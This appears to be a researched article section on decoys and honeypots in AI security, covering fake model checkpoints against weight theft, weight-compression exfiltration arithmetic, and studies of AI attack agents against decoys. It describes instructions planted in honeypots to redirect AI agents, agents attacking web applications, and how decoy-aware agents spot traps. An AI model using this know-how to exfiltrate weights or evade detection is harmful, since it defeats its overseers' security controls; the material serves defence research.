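Prepared answers and blocked outgoing connections largely prevent a decoy from harming third parties. Ollure also keeps a separate memory for each visitor, so if one visitor puts a fraudulent message in a model, no other visitor receives it. A decoy that runs a real model lacks some of this protection, because attackers may be able to use its answers in an attack even if it can't open outgoing connections.

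Decoys that try to influence their visitors can also affect harmless visitors. In one experiment, Vero and colleagues told the decoy's model to send hidden instructions to any visitor it classified as an AI agent. The model also inserted such instructions into its replies to the harmless tests, and the decoys' pass rate on those tests fell from 84% to 62%.

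## 2024–2026: fake weights, keys and notebooks inside an organisation

Decoys among a company's own files can give early warning of intruders already in its network and of employees who misuse their access. Public honeypots reveal little about either group. For an AI company, the obvious decoy is a fake checkpoint that a thief might find while looking for the real weights. RAND, an American research institute, recommended this in 2024, and OWASP's *General controls* recommends AI honeypots more broadly. Neither source cites evidence that a fake checkpoint has caught anyone.

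### Official guidance

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each including the measures of the levels below it. The report covers 38 methods of attack and attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to governments with large resources, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

SL1 and SL2 include no honeypots. They rely on measures such as encrypting the weights, logging who opens them and requiring hardware security keys. Honeypots first appear at SL3, alongside rules that keep the weights in a few central locations and make them hard to copy. RAND gives the example of a fake copy of the weights on a badly secured server that no employee has access to. If anyone opens the files, the security team gets an alert. Most employees should not know which honeypots are in use. SL4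 asks for "high-quality and heavily monitored honeypots", and SL5 adds nothing about them.

RAND also warns in the SL3 entry that honeypots are controversial and that "many experts believe them to be ineffective", but it doesn't give the experts' reasons or cite a test. RAND evidently sees honeypots as an addition to strong access controls, since an organisation needs many other measures to reach SL3.

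OWASP defines AI-specific honeypots as fake parts of the data, model or data science infrastructure that an organisation exposes on purpose. It doesn't tie its advice to a security level. Its eight examples include a data service with an unpatched flaw, a server labelled "lab", and a document that seems to have been exposed by accident and leads to a honeypot. Only one example, "Models imported as-is from GitHub", concerns a model, and OWASP doesn't explain how it would work as a decoy. An intruder could take over the unpatched service, so it needs particular care inside a private network.

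Some related guidance leaves out decoys. OWASP describes five controls for protecting a development environment, none of which is a decoy, although it also refers readers to its general controls. RAND's later guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, lists six controls for the weights of a deployed model, all of which involve limiting access, using secure servers or encrypting the files.

### How to build a decoy checkpoint

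The properties that Bowen and colleagues defined for decoy documents also apply to a checkpoint, but a checkpoint has more parts that must agree with one another. A company that wants a fake copy of a model with 70 billion parameters has to decide on the following:

- *Name and location.* The folder should look like a working copy that somebody forgot to delete, and its name should follow the same pattern as the real ones. Such copies are believable because people make these mistakes. RAND cites a 2023 news report that Microsoft's AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data.
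- *Configuration.* The configuration file gives the number of layers in the model and the width of each layer. In a common design, the number of parameters is roughly 12 × layers × width². With 80 layers and a width of 8,192, this gives about 64 billion, and the vocabulary tables and other parts add a few billion more.
- *Size.* At 2 bytes per parameter, 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes (GB). A thief who finds only 14 GB next to that configuration will suspect a fake. Some disks allow a "sparse" file, which appears to be 140 GB but takes up almost no space. Anyone who reads it finds only zeros, so it is safer to store the full amount of data, which costs a few dollars a month at typical cloud prices.
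- *Contents.* Random numbers with the same spread as real weights will pass a quick inspection. They produce nonsense when the thief runs the model, but by then the alarm has gone off. If the company encrypts its real weights, random bytes are enough, because encrypted data looks random too. An old working model would make a poor decoy, since the thief could use it.
- *Logs.* A training log should show the loss falling over time, with dates and machine names that match the company's other records.
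- *Permissions.* Employees' accounts should have no access, so that honest staff can't open the files while browsing. An intruder still needs a way in. The company could give access to a service account, which is an account for programs instead of people, and leave its key in a configuration file. The intruder then sets off one alarm by using the key and another by opening the checkpoint.
- *Alarm.* The system should report both listing the folder and reading a file. Listing gives the earlier warning, but harmless programs do it often. Reading part of a weights file is stronger evidence.

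The company also has to check that its storage service records these events. Some services record reads only if the customer turns this on, and the records may arrive several minutes late. The records should go to a system that the intruder can't alter. From SL2 onwards, RAND asks for logs that nobody can edit, and at SL4 it asks for hardware that enforces this.

### How long a thief needs to copy the weights

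The time available to respond depends on how quickly the thief can copy the real files. There are 8 bits in a byte, so 140 GB is 1,120 gigabits. At 1 gigabit per second, copying takes

1,120 / 1 = 1,120 seconds ≈ 19 minutes.

If a thief looks at the decoy only briefly before copying the real weights, the security team has just 19 minutes to respond, and less if the connection is faster. Copying the whole decoy first takes the thief another 19 minutes.

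Compression reduces the time much more. Developers normally compress a model only as far as it still runs well, but a thief can accept more damage and repair the model later. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. Their method divides the weights into small groups, replaces each group with the closest match from a short list, and then applies the same process to the remaining errors. After the theft, the attacker decompresses the weights and trains the model a little further to recover its performance.

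Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter. After further training on a billion tokens, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was only 1.6% lower than the original's. They describe this as 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. They suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might be compressible 160-fold, because its weights stayed numerically close to the originals at 0.1 bits per parameter. That closeness is weaker evidence than a test of accuracy, since a model restored with small numerical errors may still work badly.

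The table shows the effect of different amounts of compression on the 140 GB model. The last column assumes that staff can take only 400 kilobytes of results per hour off the server. RAND gives this limit as an example at SL3, for a server where approved staff can run any code on the weights.

| Compression | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 400 kilobytes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
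| None | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 40 years |
| 4 bits per parameter | 35 GB | 4.7 minutes | 10 years |
| 16-fold | 8.75 GB | 70 seconds | 2.5 years |
| 100-fold | 1.4 GB | 11 seconds | 146 days |

The figures leave out the time needed to compress the weights, which the thief would probably have to do on the company's own machines. But if the thief already has a compressed copy and an open gigabit connection, the copy will be gone before anyone can investigate an alarm. With the limit in place, the team has months to investigate, so a decoy checkpoint is much more useful in a network that restricts outgoing data. RAND advises setting such limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their real size, and preferably smaller. The results from Brown and colleagues support assuming a size below a tenth.

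Compression also helps a thief who sends the weights out slowly to avoid notice. In the model that Brown and colleagues use, the defender has the same chance p of detecting the theft each day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability

(1 − p)^T.

If the chance of detecting the theft is 1% per day and the theft takes 100 days, it succeeds 37% of the time. With 16-fold compression, it takes 6.25 days and succeeds 94% of the time. A decoy can raise the alarm while the intruder is still searching for the weights, and compression doesn't shorten that search.

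If the theft succeeds, a watermark in the real weights may help the owner identify the stolen copy. Brown and colleagues compared this kind of watermark with making the weights harder to compress and making them harder to find. They considered the watermark the most promising defence because it was effective and required few resources.

### How many decoys to place

Suppose an intruder knows that the weights are somewhere on the network but not where. There are r real stores and k decoys. Let w be the chance that the intruder tries a particular decoy next, divided by the chance of trying a particular real store. The probability that the intruder touches a decoy first is

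P = k · w / (r + k · w).

With one real store and four equally attractive decoys, P = 4 / 5, or 80%. If each decoy is half as attractive as the real store, P = 2 / 3, or 67%. Four more equally attractive decoys would raise the 80% to only 89% and double the number the company has to maintain.

If researchers have left five real copies of the weights around the network, an intruder will find one of four equally attractive decoys first only 44% of the time. Keeping the weights in a few central places, as RAND advises, therefore also makes decoys more effective.

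The hardest number to estimate is w. In the red-team experiment by Ferguson-Walter and colleagues, attackers targeted a given decoy about as often as a given real machine, which suggests a w of about 1. But those decoys imitated ordinary computers, whereas a fake checkpoint has to convince someone who can compare its configuration, size and history with those of real models.

The formula also assumes the intruder has to guess. An intruder who reads the model server's settings can see which checkpoint it loads and go straight to it. If three intruders in ten know the path, the 80% falls to 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%.

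### Insiders

An employee who works with the weights already knows their path and has no reason to touch a decoy. At SL3, RAND would still let up to 20 people copy the weights. RAND describes how an attacker might bribe or threaten such people, or train someone to be a strong candidate for a sensitive job. A bribed employee could also tell an outside group which checkpoint is real, and the decoys would then fail against that group too.

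Decoys are more likely to catch employees who go looking for the weights without access than those who already have it. For staff with access, RAND instead calls for extensive screening every six months, and for approval from at least two people for changes to sensitive code. RAND also wants employees to report worrying behaviour. It cites an American defence study in which people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data.

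To deter theft, RAND also recommends telling employees that the company monitors their use of the weights. The company can do this and still keep the decoys secret, as with the vague warning in the red-team experiment.

### Keys, notebooks, trackers and vector databases

A decoy key is simpler than a decoy checkpoint. The company creates a key with no permissions, leaves it in a settings file or notebook, and sets an alarm for any attempt to use it. Intruders expect to find keys there. RAND cites a developer who searched a public collection of Python software in 2023 and found 57 working keys for Amazon's cloud. Nobody tried Hammouchi and Lenzini's keys, but the researchers hadn't yet planted any where intruders would expect to find them.

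*When the Attacker is an AI* (Singh, 2026) describes whole fake accounts, which Singh's company sells. They have names such as "Model Administrator" or "Vector DB Auditor" and appear to have broad access to AI systems. An intruder who logs in can do nothing with the account, and the attempt raises an alarm. Singh claims that these alarms are never false but gives no data. The claim is doubtful, because an organisation's own security testers, or an administrator checking for unused accounts, may also try to log in. An intruder who can read the account's full permissions before logging in may also notice that they don't match its name.

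Unlike a fake checkpoint, decoy notebooks and experiment trackers can protect the methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems. This knowledge, the subject of RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), is spread across code, documents, conversations and experimental systems, so a thief may want a company's research notes even without its weights. A fake notebook server with a project name that no team uses would raise an alarm when somebody logs in. RAND points out that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen is sometimes enough to leak the knowledge, and no decoy would help in those cases.

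A fake entry in a shared experiment tracker is a less reliable alarm, because researchers routinely browse one another's results. It works better as a pointer to the decoy checkpoint, which carries the alarm instead. The entry could describe an unusually good training run and give the checkpoint's location. Honest colleagues may also be curious about a good result, so the checkpoint files still need restricted permissions.

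In a vector database, the decoy should be a separate collection of documents that no application searches, because a fake passage in a real collection could be returned in answer to a legitimate user's question. The separate collection detects people who explore the database, but not someone who poisons a real collection. Acalvio, the company behind Singh's article, concedes that decoys can't check every entry. It argues that they can still catch an AI agent that has read a poisoned passage and then tries to use a fake account or tool.

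OWASP's *Input threats* also lists access to a honeypot as one sign that a company's own agents may be working together against its rules. But an agent with broad permission to search files could find a decoy by accident, so the company needs a record of the task that led it there.

### False alarms

A decoy has no legitimate users, but some programs, such as backup software, search indexers and virus scanners, read every file on a network. If a nightly backup sets off the alarm, the decoy produces 365 false alarms a year. If a real intruder also sets it off once a year, only 1 alarm in 366 is real.

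Telling the backup program to skip the decoy prevents false alarms, but anyone who reads the program's settings can then see which folder it skips. The alarm could instead ignore the backup program's account, but that account can read almost everything, so it is an attractive target for an intruder. A better compromise is to ignore the account only when it connects from its usual machine at its usual time.

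Other security measures can cause false alarms too. At SL2, RAND suggests regular searches for copies of the weights stored against the rules, and such a search should find a convincing decoy. SL3 adds continuous testing by people who try to break in. When these testers open a decoy, the security team learns whether the alarm works, if it can confirm afterwards who opened it.

### Secrecy and upkeep

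The people who answer the alarms and those who manage the storage system have to know about the decoys, but engineers who deploy models don't necessarily need to. OWASP recommends recording a checksum, a short value calculated from a file's contents, for every approved model and confirming that the file still matches it before deployment. A decoy would fail this check, so nobody could deploy it by mistake.

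A thief can also use the list of approved checksums to tell which models are real. OWASP recommends keeping an inventory of models as well, which creates the same problem if the inventory omits the decoy. The company can restrict access to these lists, or keep a general inventory that includes the decoys and a private one that doesn't.

Decoys also become less convincing over time. If the company has released three new models since it created the fake checkpoint, a thief has little reason to take it. The company should update the name, configuration and dates with each release, and check that the planted key still leads to the right folder.

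A company that uses decoys should also test the alarm. At SL4, RAND recommends software that repeatedly tries to copy itself out of the protected environment, to check that the environment is isolated. The company could similarly have a program read a decoy each month, then check that the person on duty receives the alert. Without such tests, a year with no alerts could mean that there were no intruders or that the alarm had stopped working.

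### Responding to an alarm

A decoy is of little use if nobody can respond to its alarm before the intruder gets the weights out. RAND asks for a qualified team on call at all hours from SL2 onwards, a lower security level than the one at which it first recommends honeypots. In the example where the intruder has an 80% chance of touching a decoy first, a team that responds in time to half of the alarms would stop the theft only 40% of the time.

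A compressed copy can be transferred out in about a minute, so the first response may have to be automatic. The system could block outgoing connections from the machine that opened the decoy and suspend the account. If the alarm is false, an engineer loses some working time. Shutting down a large training run would be far more expensive, so a person should make that decision.

The team should also check the logs of the real weights immediately, because the intruder may have started copying the real files before setting off the decoy's alarm.

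### Whether an ordinary decoy key is enough

A decoy key costs almost nothing and, unlike fake weights, doesn't need 140 GB of believable data. It can also give an earlier warning, because intruders often need login details to reach the storage system. False alarms are rarer too, because backup software may copy the file containing the key but won't log in with it. This makes a decoy key the better first choice for most organisations.

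However, an intruder who takes over an employee's computer may be able to use that person's access and not need the key. A careful thief may also leave unfamiliar keys alone. In a company that requires hardware security keys for access to the weights, as RAND recommends from SL2, a plain text key that seems to open them would look suspicious. A decoy checkpoint can still catch these intruders if they search the storage system. It also shows that they want model weights, whereas someone who tries a general cloud key may just want a machine to mine cryptocurrency.

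One or two decoy checkpoints are a cheap addition for a company that already limits outgoing data and has staff to answer alarms. A company without these should probably spend the money on protecting its real weights instead.

This judgement rests more on reasoning than on evidence. RAND's entry cites no trials, OWASP gives examples without results, and Singh gives no figures. In the red-team experiment, the closest controlled test, participants attacked an ordinary company network and were not looking for model weights. Companies could collect better evidence from exercises they may already run. At SL3, RAND recommends hiring an outside team to attack the organisation and giving that team employee login details to test for insider threats. If the organisation also hid decoy checkpoints, it could record how often the team opened a decoy before the real weights and how long staff took to respond.

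## 2024–2026: decoys against AI agents that carry out attacks

AI agents that carry out attacks often fall for decoys in tests, so decoys are useful for detecting them. Keeping an agent away from the real target is harder, because it can try the decoy and then continue its attack.

### Finding agents among ordinary attackers

Scripts and people constantly attack public servers, so an operator has to work out which visitors are AI agents. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, combined two tests to do this. They modified Cowrie, a widely used honeypot that imitates a remote login server, and hid instructions for language models in its login message, its files and the output of common commands. One of these instructions, presented as an "important message", was to enter the command "cat8193" before continuing the task.

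Unlike an ordinary script, a person can understand such a message and might respond as an agent would, so Reworr and Volkov also measured response times. In their own trials, agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Most scripts respond just as quickly as agents, so a visitor had to pass both tests to count as a confirmed agent.

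The researchers ran the honeypot on 10 addresses in several countries for about three months. In the January 2025 version of their paper, they report 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible agents. One of these visitors followed an instruction with a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another followed the instructions but often took more than 10 seconds, and they think this was probably a person.

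These figures don't mean that one attacker in a million was an AI agent, because a single script can make thousands of attempts. The method also misses any agent that ignores the planted instructions, and it could miss a model that takes longer than 1.7 seconds because it reasons at length before each command. The count is also old, and by late August 2026 criminals and spies were using ARTEX, a publicly available attack program that runs several AI agents, according to *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026).

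Planted instructions have also become less reliable because developers increasingly train models to resist them and build similar resistance into the programs that run the models' commands. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that doesn't require the agent to obey a hidden command. Its decoys ask for information before handing over something the agent is trying to get. For example, a fake MCP server offers access keys for a group of electrical substations, but the agent must first name its model and write a short text for each request.

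They rate each request for information, g, by how differently two agents would answer it:

δ(g) = average over pairs of agents of TV(answers of one agent, answers of the other)

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if two agents give each answer with the same frequency and 1 if they have no answers in common. If every agent fills in a form with "admin", the distance between any two of them is 0. If one model begins its text with "Updated" 90% of the time and "Changed" 10% of the time, and another does the reverse, the distance is 0.8.

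If the agent doesn't give a valid model name, the system compares its writing with samples from known models. On two decoys, this correctly identified which of 15 models was used in at least 90% of cases. Pasquini and colleagues also told six models to give false names, and their writing still helped to identify them. But the comparison always picks the closest known model, so it misidentifies any model that isn't among its samples.

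These decoys see only the requests and commands that reach them, unlike Symantec's, which posed as the model and received the agent's full instructions.

### A questionnaire for human attackers

Operators also want to know which decoys attackers will touch. Testing this on a real system takes a lot of work, so *Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) uses a questionnaire. It shows 174 snapshots of text that an intruder might see, such as file lists, server settings and web traffic. 80 are ordinary, 23 contain a real weakness and 71 contain a decoy.

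Participants could mark any line as something they would exploit or as a trap they would avoid. One snapshot shows a home folder with a planted file called "keys.json". Anyone who marked the file's line as something they would exploit had fallen for the trap.

The 47 participants were 35 security professionals, most of whom build security products, and 12 people who take part in hacking competitions. They marked the decoy for exploitation in 37% of their answers and recognised it as a trap in 15%. They marked real weaknesses for exploitation in 44%. They also marked at least one line in 44% of their answers to ordinary snapshots, which contained neither a decoy nor a deliberate weakness.

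Kahlhofer and colleagues then tested whether decoys divert attention from real weaknesses. They showed participants the same weakness with and without a decoy beside it and calculated

relative risk = share who marked the weakness with the decoy present / share who marked it without the decoy.

Across the five kinds of decoy in the experiment, decoys reduced the chance of marking the weakness by an average of 22%, a relative risk of 0.78. For example, if 50% mark the weakness when it is alone, 39% would mark it when there is a decoy. Only two of the five kinds had a statistically significant effect on their own, with reductions of 32% and 27%.

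### The same questions for 21 models

In 2026, Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3 gave the 174 snapshots to 21 language models from 10 providers and collected three answers per model for each snapshot, 10,962 in total. Horizon3's *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) summarises their preprint, *Honeyquest for LLMs*, for customers. The table shows how often models and people marked a decoy or a real weakness for exploitation.

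| What the snapshot contained | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy in a list of files | 82% | 42% |
| Decoy in server settings | 87% | 54% |
| Decoy in a web server's reply | 84% | 36% |
| Decoy in a list of web requests | 70% | 30% |
| Any decoy | 78.5% | 37% |
| Real weakness | 77.6% | 44% |

The rates for individual models ranged from 61% to 92%, all above the human average of 37%. *Hacking the Hackers* also claims that every model did worse than "the best human attackers", but it compares the models with the average for all 47 participants.

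Snehal Antani, Horizon3's chief executive, gave a higher figure in an interview sponsored by the company. He told Alex Kantrowitz of Big Technology that AI clicks on decoys 92% of the time, compared with 37% for an expert human. In Horizon3's chart, only four of the 21 models reach 92%: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. So Antani was apparently comparing the most easily fooled models with the average person. The models also only marked lines of text and didn't click on anything.

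Even the 78.5% may exaggerate how attractive decoys are to models. Honeyquest counts an answer as a hit if any of the marked lines contains the decoy. In a list of nine files with one decoy, someone who marks one file at random has an 11% chance of hitting it, and someone who marks five has a 56% chance. Kahlhofer and colleagues considered this problem minor because their participants marked every line in only 0.19% of answers, but models might mark many more lines than people do.

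Models marked decoys 2.1 times as often as people did, but they also marked real weaknesses 1.8 times as often. This suggests that the models were generally readier to mark anything interesting, which could explain much of the difference for decoys. The share of ordinary snapshots in which the models marked something would help to settle this, but *Hacking the Hackers* doesn't report it.

### Why models attack what they suspect

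The models often described a decoy as suspicious and marked it anyway. When a model's written reasoning mentioned a trap, the model still fell for one 73% of the time and avoided it 20%. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98% of cases and fell for 73% of them. Llama 4 Maverick mentioned traps in 10% of cases and fell for 68%.

One explanation is that the questionnaire has no penalty for touching a trap. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a probability q that a password is real. A real one is worth V, and setting off an alarm costs C. Trying the password is worthwhile on average if

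q · V > (1 − q) · C.

If q is 10% and V is 100, trying the password gains 10 points on average when alarms carry no penalty. If an alarm ends the attack and subtracts 50 points, trying it loses 35 points on average. In the questionnaire C is zero, so it can make sense to mark something that is probably a trap. Claude Opus 4.7's reasoning fits this explanation. It described an extremely old software version as "possibly a honeypot banner, but worth probing". People also faced no penalty in the questionnaire, but they may have imagined the consequences of a real alarm.

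Antani blames the models' training, which he says relied on public material and hacking exercises and included very little data from real company networks. In such exercises, an obvious weakness is often the intended solution, and there is usually no penalty for a wrong guess. His explanation is plausible, but Horizon3's experiment didn't compare models with different training.

The 73% figure also seems to include cases where a model flagged one item as suspicious and attacked another. In an example from *Hacking the Hackers*, Kimi K2.5 described two lines as likely traps and then marked a third, which was also a decoy. The model failed to recognise the third decoy, but the example doesn't show that it ignored its own warning.

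Horizon3 also reports almost no correlation between how often a model mentioned traps and how often it fell for them (r = 0.08, p = 0.73). Because this compares different models, it doesn't show whether a particular model is more careful when its reasoning mentions a trap.

### Detection without diversion

The 22% reduction that Kahlhofer and colleagues measured in people didn't appear in the models. *Hacking the Hackers* reports the effect as +9.9% and calls it "statistically absent". A model can mark the decoy and the real weakness in the same answer, so the decoy doesn't protect the weakness. Horizon3 concludes that companies should use decoys to raise alarms and assume that the real target is still under attack.

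This is sensible advice, but a questionnaire is a poor test of whether decoys divert attackers. hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model answered a single fixed prompt and had no tools or memory. The models could mark extra lines without penalty, but a working agent has a limited number of steps, and any it uses on a decoy can't be used against the real target. Horizon3 also sells security products, so tests by other researchers are particularly useful.

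### AgentSnare

In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested decoys on attacking agents, using 15 web applications from CVE-Bench, a collection of laboratory copies of software with published security flaws. Agents using each of four models attacked every application three times, with up to 200 actions per attempt. The table counts a model–application pair as a success for the attacker if at least one of the three attempts worked.

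| Defence | Successful attacks (of 60 pairs) | Actions spent on the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | – |
| 13 fixed decoys and tricks | 29 | – |
| Cowrie, with prepared replies | 19 | 15.6% |
| HoneyLLMd, with replies written by a language model | 13 | 28.4% |
| AgentSnare | 0 | 49.9% |

The 13 fixed decoys made no difference. They included false data and other tricks like those Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky designed for AI agents in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*. The agents ignored six decoys that were unrelated to what they were trying at the time. They tried five others, such as fake login details, but gave up on them after one or two checks. The remaining two failed because the agents had already found a working attack.

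These results partly support Horizon3's conclusion. An agent that tries a fake login once and moves on has set off an alarm without being diverted. But the six decoys that agents ignored would have raised no alarm, so an agent can be harder to tempt during an attack than the questionnaire suggests.

AgentSnare keeps the agent occupied by inventing more of the decoy as the agent explores it:

1. A program in front of the real application advertises a fake maintenance login in places that attackers usually check.
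2. An agent that uses the login reaches what looks like a server. When it opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one. A settings file might contain the address of a fake database and an account to use there.
3. Another program checks the new file against everything the agent has already seen and rejects any contradiction.
4. The program remembers every accepted detail and every change the agent makes, so that the fake database is still there when the agent looks for it.

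Wang and colleagues trained the small model on simulated attacks. For each request, a larger model wrote several possible replies, and a simulated attacker reacted to each one. The researchers kept the reply most likely to make the attacker continue exploring.

Of the agents' claims to have completed their task, 89.5% relied on evidence from the decoy. But the agents never entirely stopped attacking the real application. AgentSnare protected it by using up their actions, without blocking them or repairing the flaw, so an agent allowed more than 200 actions, or several agents working together, might still succeed.

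### Moving the intruder to a copy

Roh and colleagues used decoys to decide when to move an attacker away from the real application. Before the attack, two agents using Claude Opus 4.8 read the application's code and planned fake pages, links and login details. During the attack, a program called a router monitored each visitor. Once a visitor touched a decoy, the router sent all their later requests to an isolated copy of the application containing a fake secret.

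The agent only has to interact with the decoy once, so the decoy works even if the agent doesn't prefer it to the real target. After that, even a successful attack damages only the copy.

Roh and colleagues tested this on 40 tasks from CVE-Bench and 20 new ones that they had not used when designing the defence. They ran each task once per defence.

| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised without defence | With decoys and router |
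|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, CVE-Bench | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| ARTEX, CVE-Bench | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In about half of ARTEX's runs with decoys, its attack worked on the copy and left the real application intact. *AgentTrap*, another defence from 2026, puts fake pages beside the real, vulnerable page, which attackers can still reach. According to Roh and colleagues, it reduced the success rate of attacks only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

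A result of zero is less certain than it looks. With no successes in n runs, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is

1 − 0.025^(1/n).

On 30 tasks, ARTEX succeeded without the defence and also had a valid run against the decoys. The confidence interval for its success rate against the decoys on these tasks has an upper end of 11.6%, so the results are compatible with about one attack in nine still getting through.

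The results also can't be attributed to the decoys alone. If a visitor sent a recognisable attack to a page that the planning agents had listed as risky, the router moved the visitor even if it had touched no decoy. A comparison with the same router but no decoys would show how much the decoys contributed.

On a public website, the router would have to recognise visitors by their network address or login session. An attacker who changed both would be treated as a new visitor. If the router moved a customer to a copy of the site by mistake, the customer's order might never reach the shop. Any attack that works before the router identifies the visitor reaches the real application.

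### Agents that expect decoys

Attackers can tell an agent to look out for decoys. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, found that agents identified 97% of honeypots when their instructions explained the signs of one, and 19% when they didn't. Operators therefore can't rely on agents not knowing these signs. But the honeypots tested were well-known programs with published weaknesses, so the result doesn't mean that agents will recognise every decoy.

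AgentSnare did better against the same decoy-aware attacker running on GPT-5.4. The agent spent 39.6% of its actions on the decoy, about the same share as GPT-5.4 without the extra instructions, and compromised none of the 15 applications. However, the share of its claims that relied on decoy evidence fell from 96.5% to 77.6%. The lack of successful attacks is weak evidence for AgentSnare, because this attacker compromised only three applications when there was no defence.

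Telling an agent to be careful seems to help it less than describing what to look for. Roh and colleagues told all their attackers to distrust convenient shortcuts and check them, but ARTEX still reported a fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks with decoys. In five of those reports, it correctly described another item as a decoy. Kimi K2.5 had similarly noticed two traps and missed the third.

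A warning can also help the defender. The security company Tracebit repeated the Tularosa red-team experiment with AI agents and found that telling them about possible decoys sharply reduced their success, according to hrbrmstr. The Honeyquest models were also alerted to possible traps, because their task included marking them, yet they still chose most of the decoys. Both results could be right, because caution can reduce an attacker's success without preventing alarms, as in the original Tularosa experiment with people. Prinos and colleagues say further experiments are needed to explain the difference.

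Developers could also train agents to avoid decoys, for example by deducting points whenever an agent sets off an alarm. That would give the agent a reason to act on its suspicions, which was missing from the questionnaire. None of these experiments tested an agent trained this way.

### What kind of bait to use

Horizon3 recommends placing obvious bait, such as files of fake passwords, wherever an attacker is likely to look. Models took obvious passwords and keys between 83% and 100% of the time. If an intruder takes each decoy with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k decoys raises an alarm is

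1 − (1 − p)^k.

From the questionnaire's averages, the chance of choosing a decoy when there is only one is 78.5% for a model and 37% for a person. With three decoys, the chance of choosing at least one rises to 99% and 75%, so extra decoys make up for much of the difference. The three-decoy figures assume that the choices are independent, which they aren't in practice, since an intruder who recognises one decoy may avoid similar ones.

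Obvious bait also has drawbacks. Many people who took the questionnaire recognised a file called "passwords.txt" as a trap, so a human intruder who finds one may become more careful. Obvious bait can also cause false alarms when honest employees or the company's own AI agents access it. A company that expects both human and AI intruders should therefore use less obvious decoys as well. Kahlhofer and colleagues found that file names containing "backup" or "config" aroused less suspicion than names containing "key" or "password".
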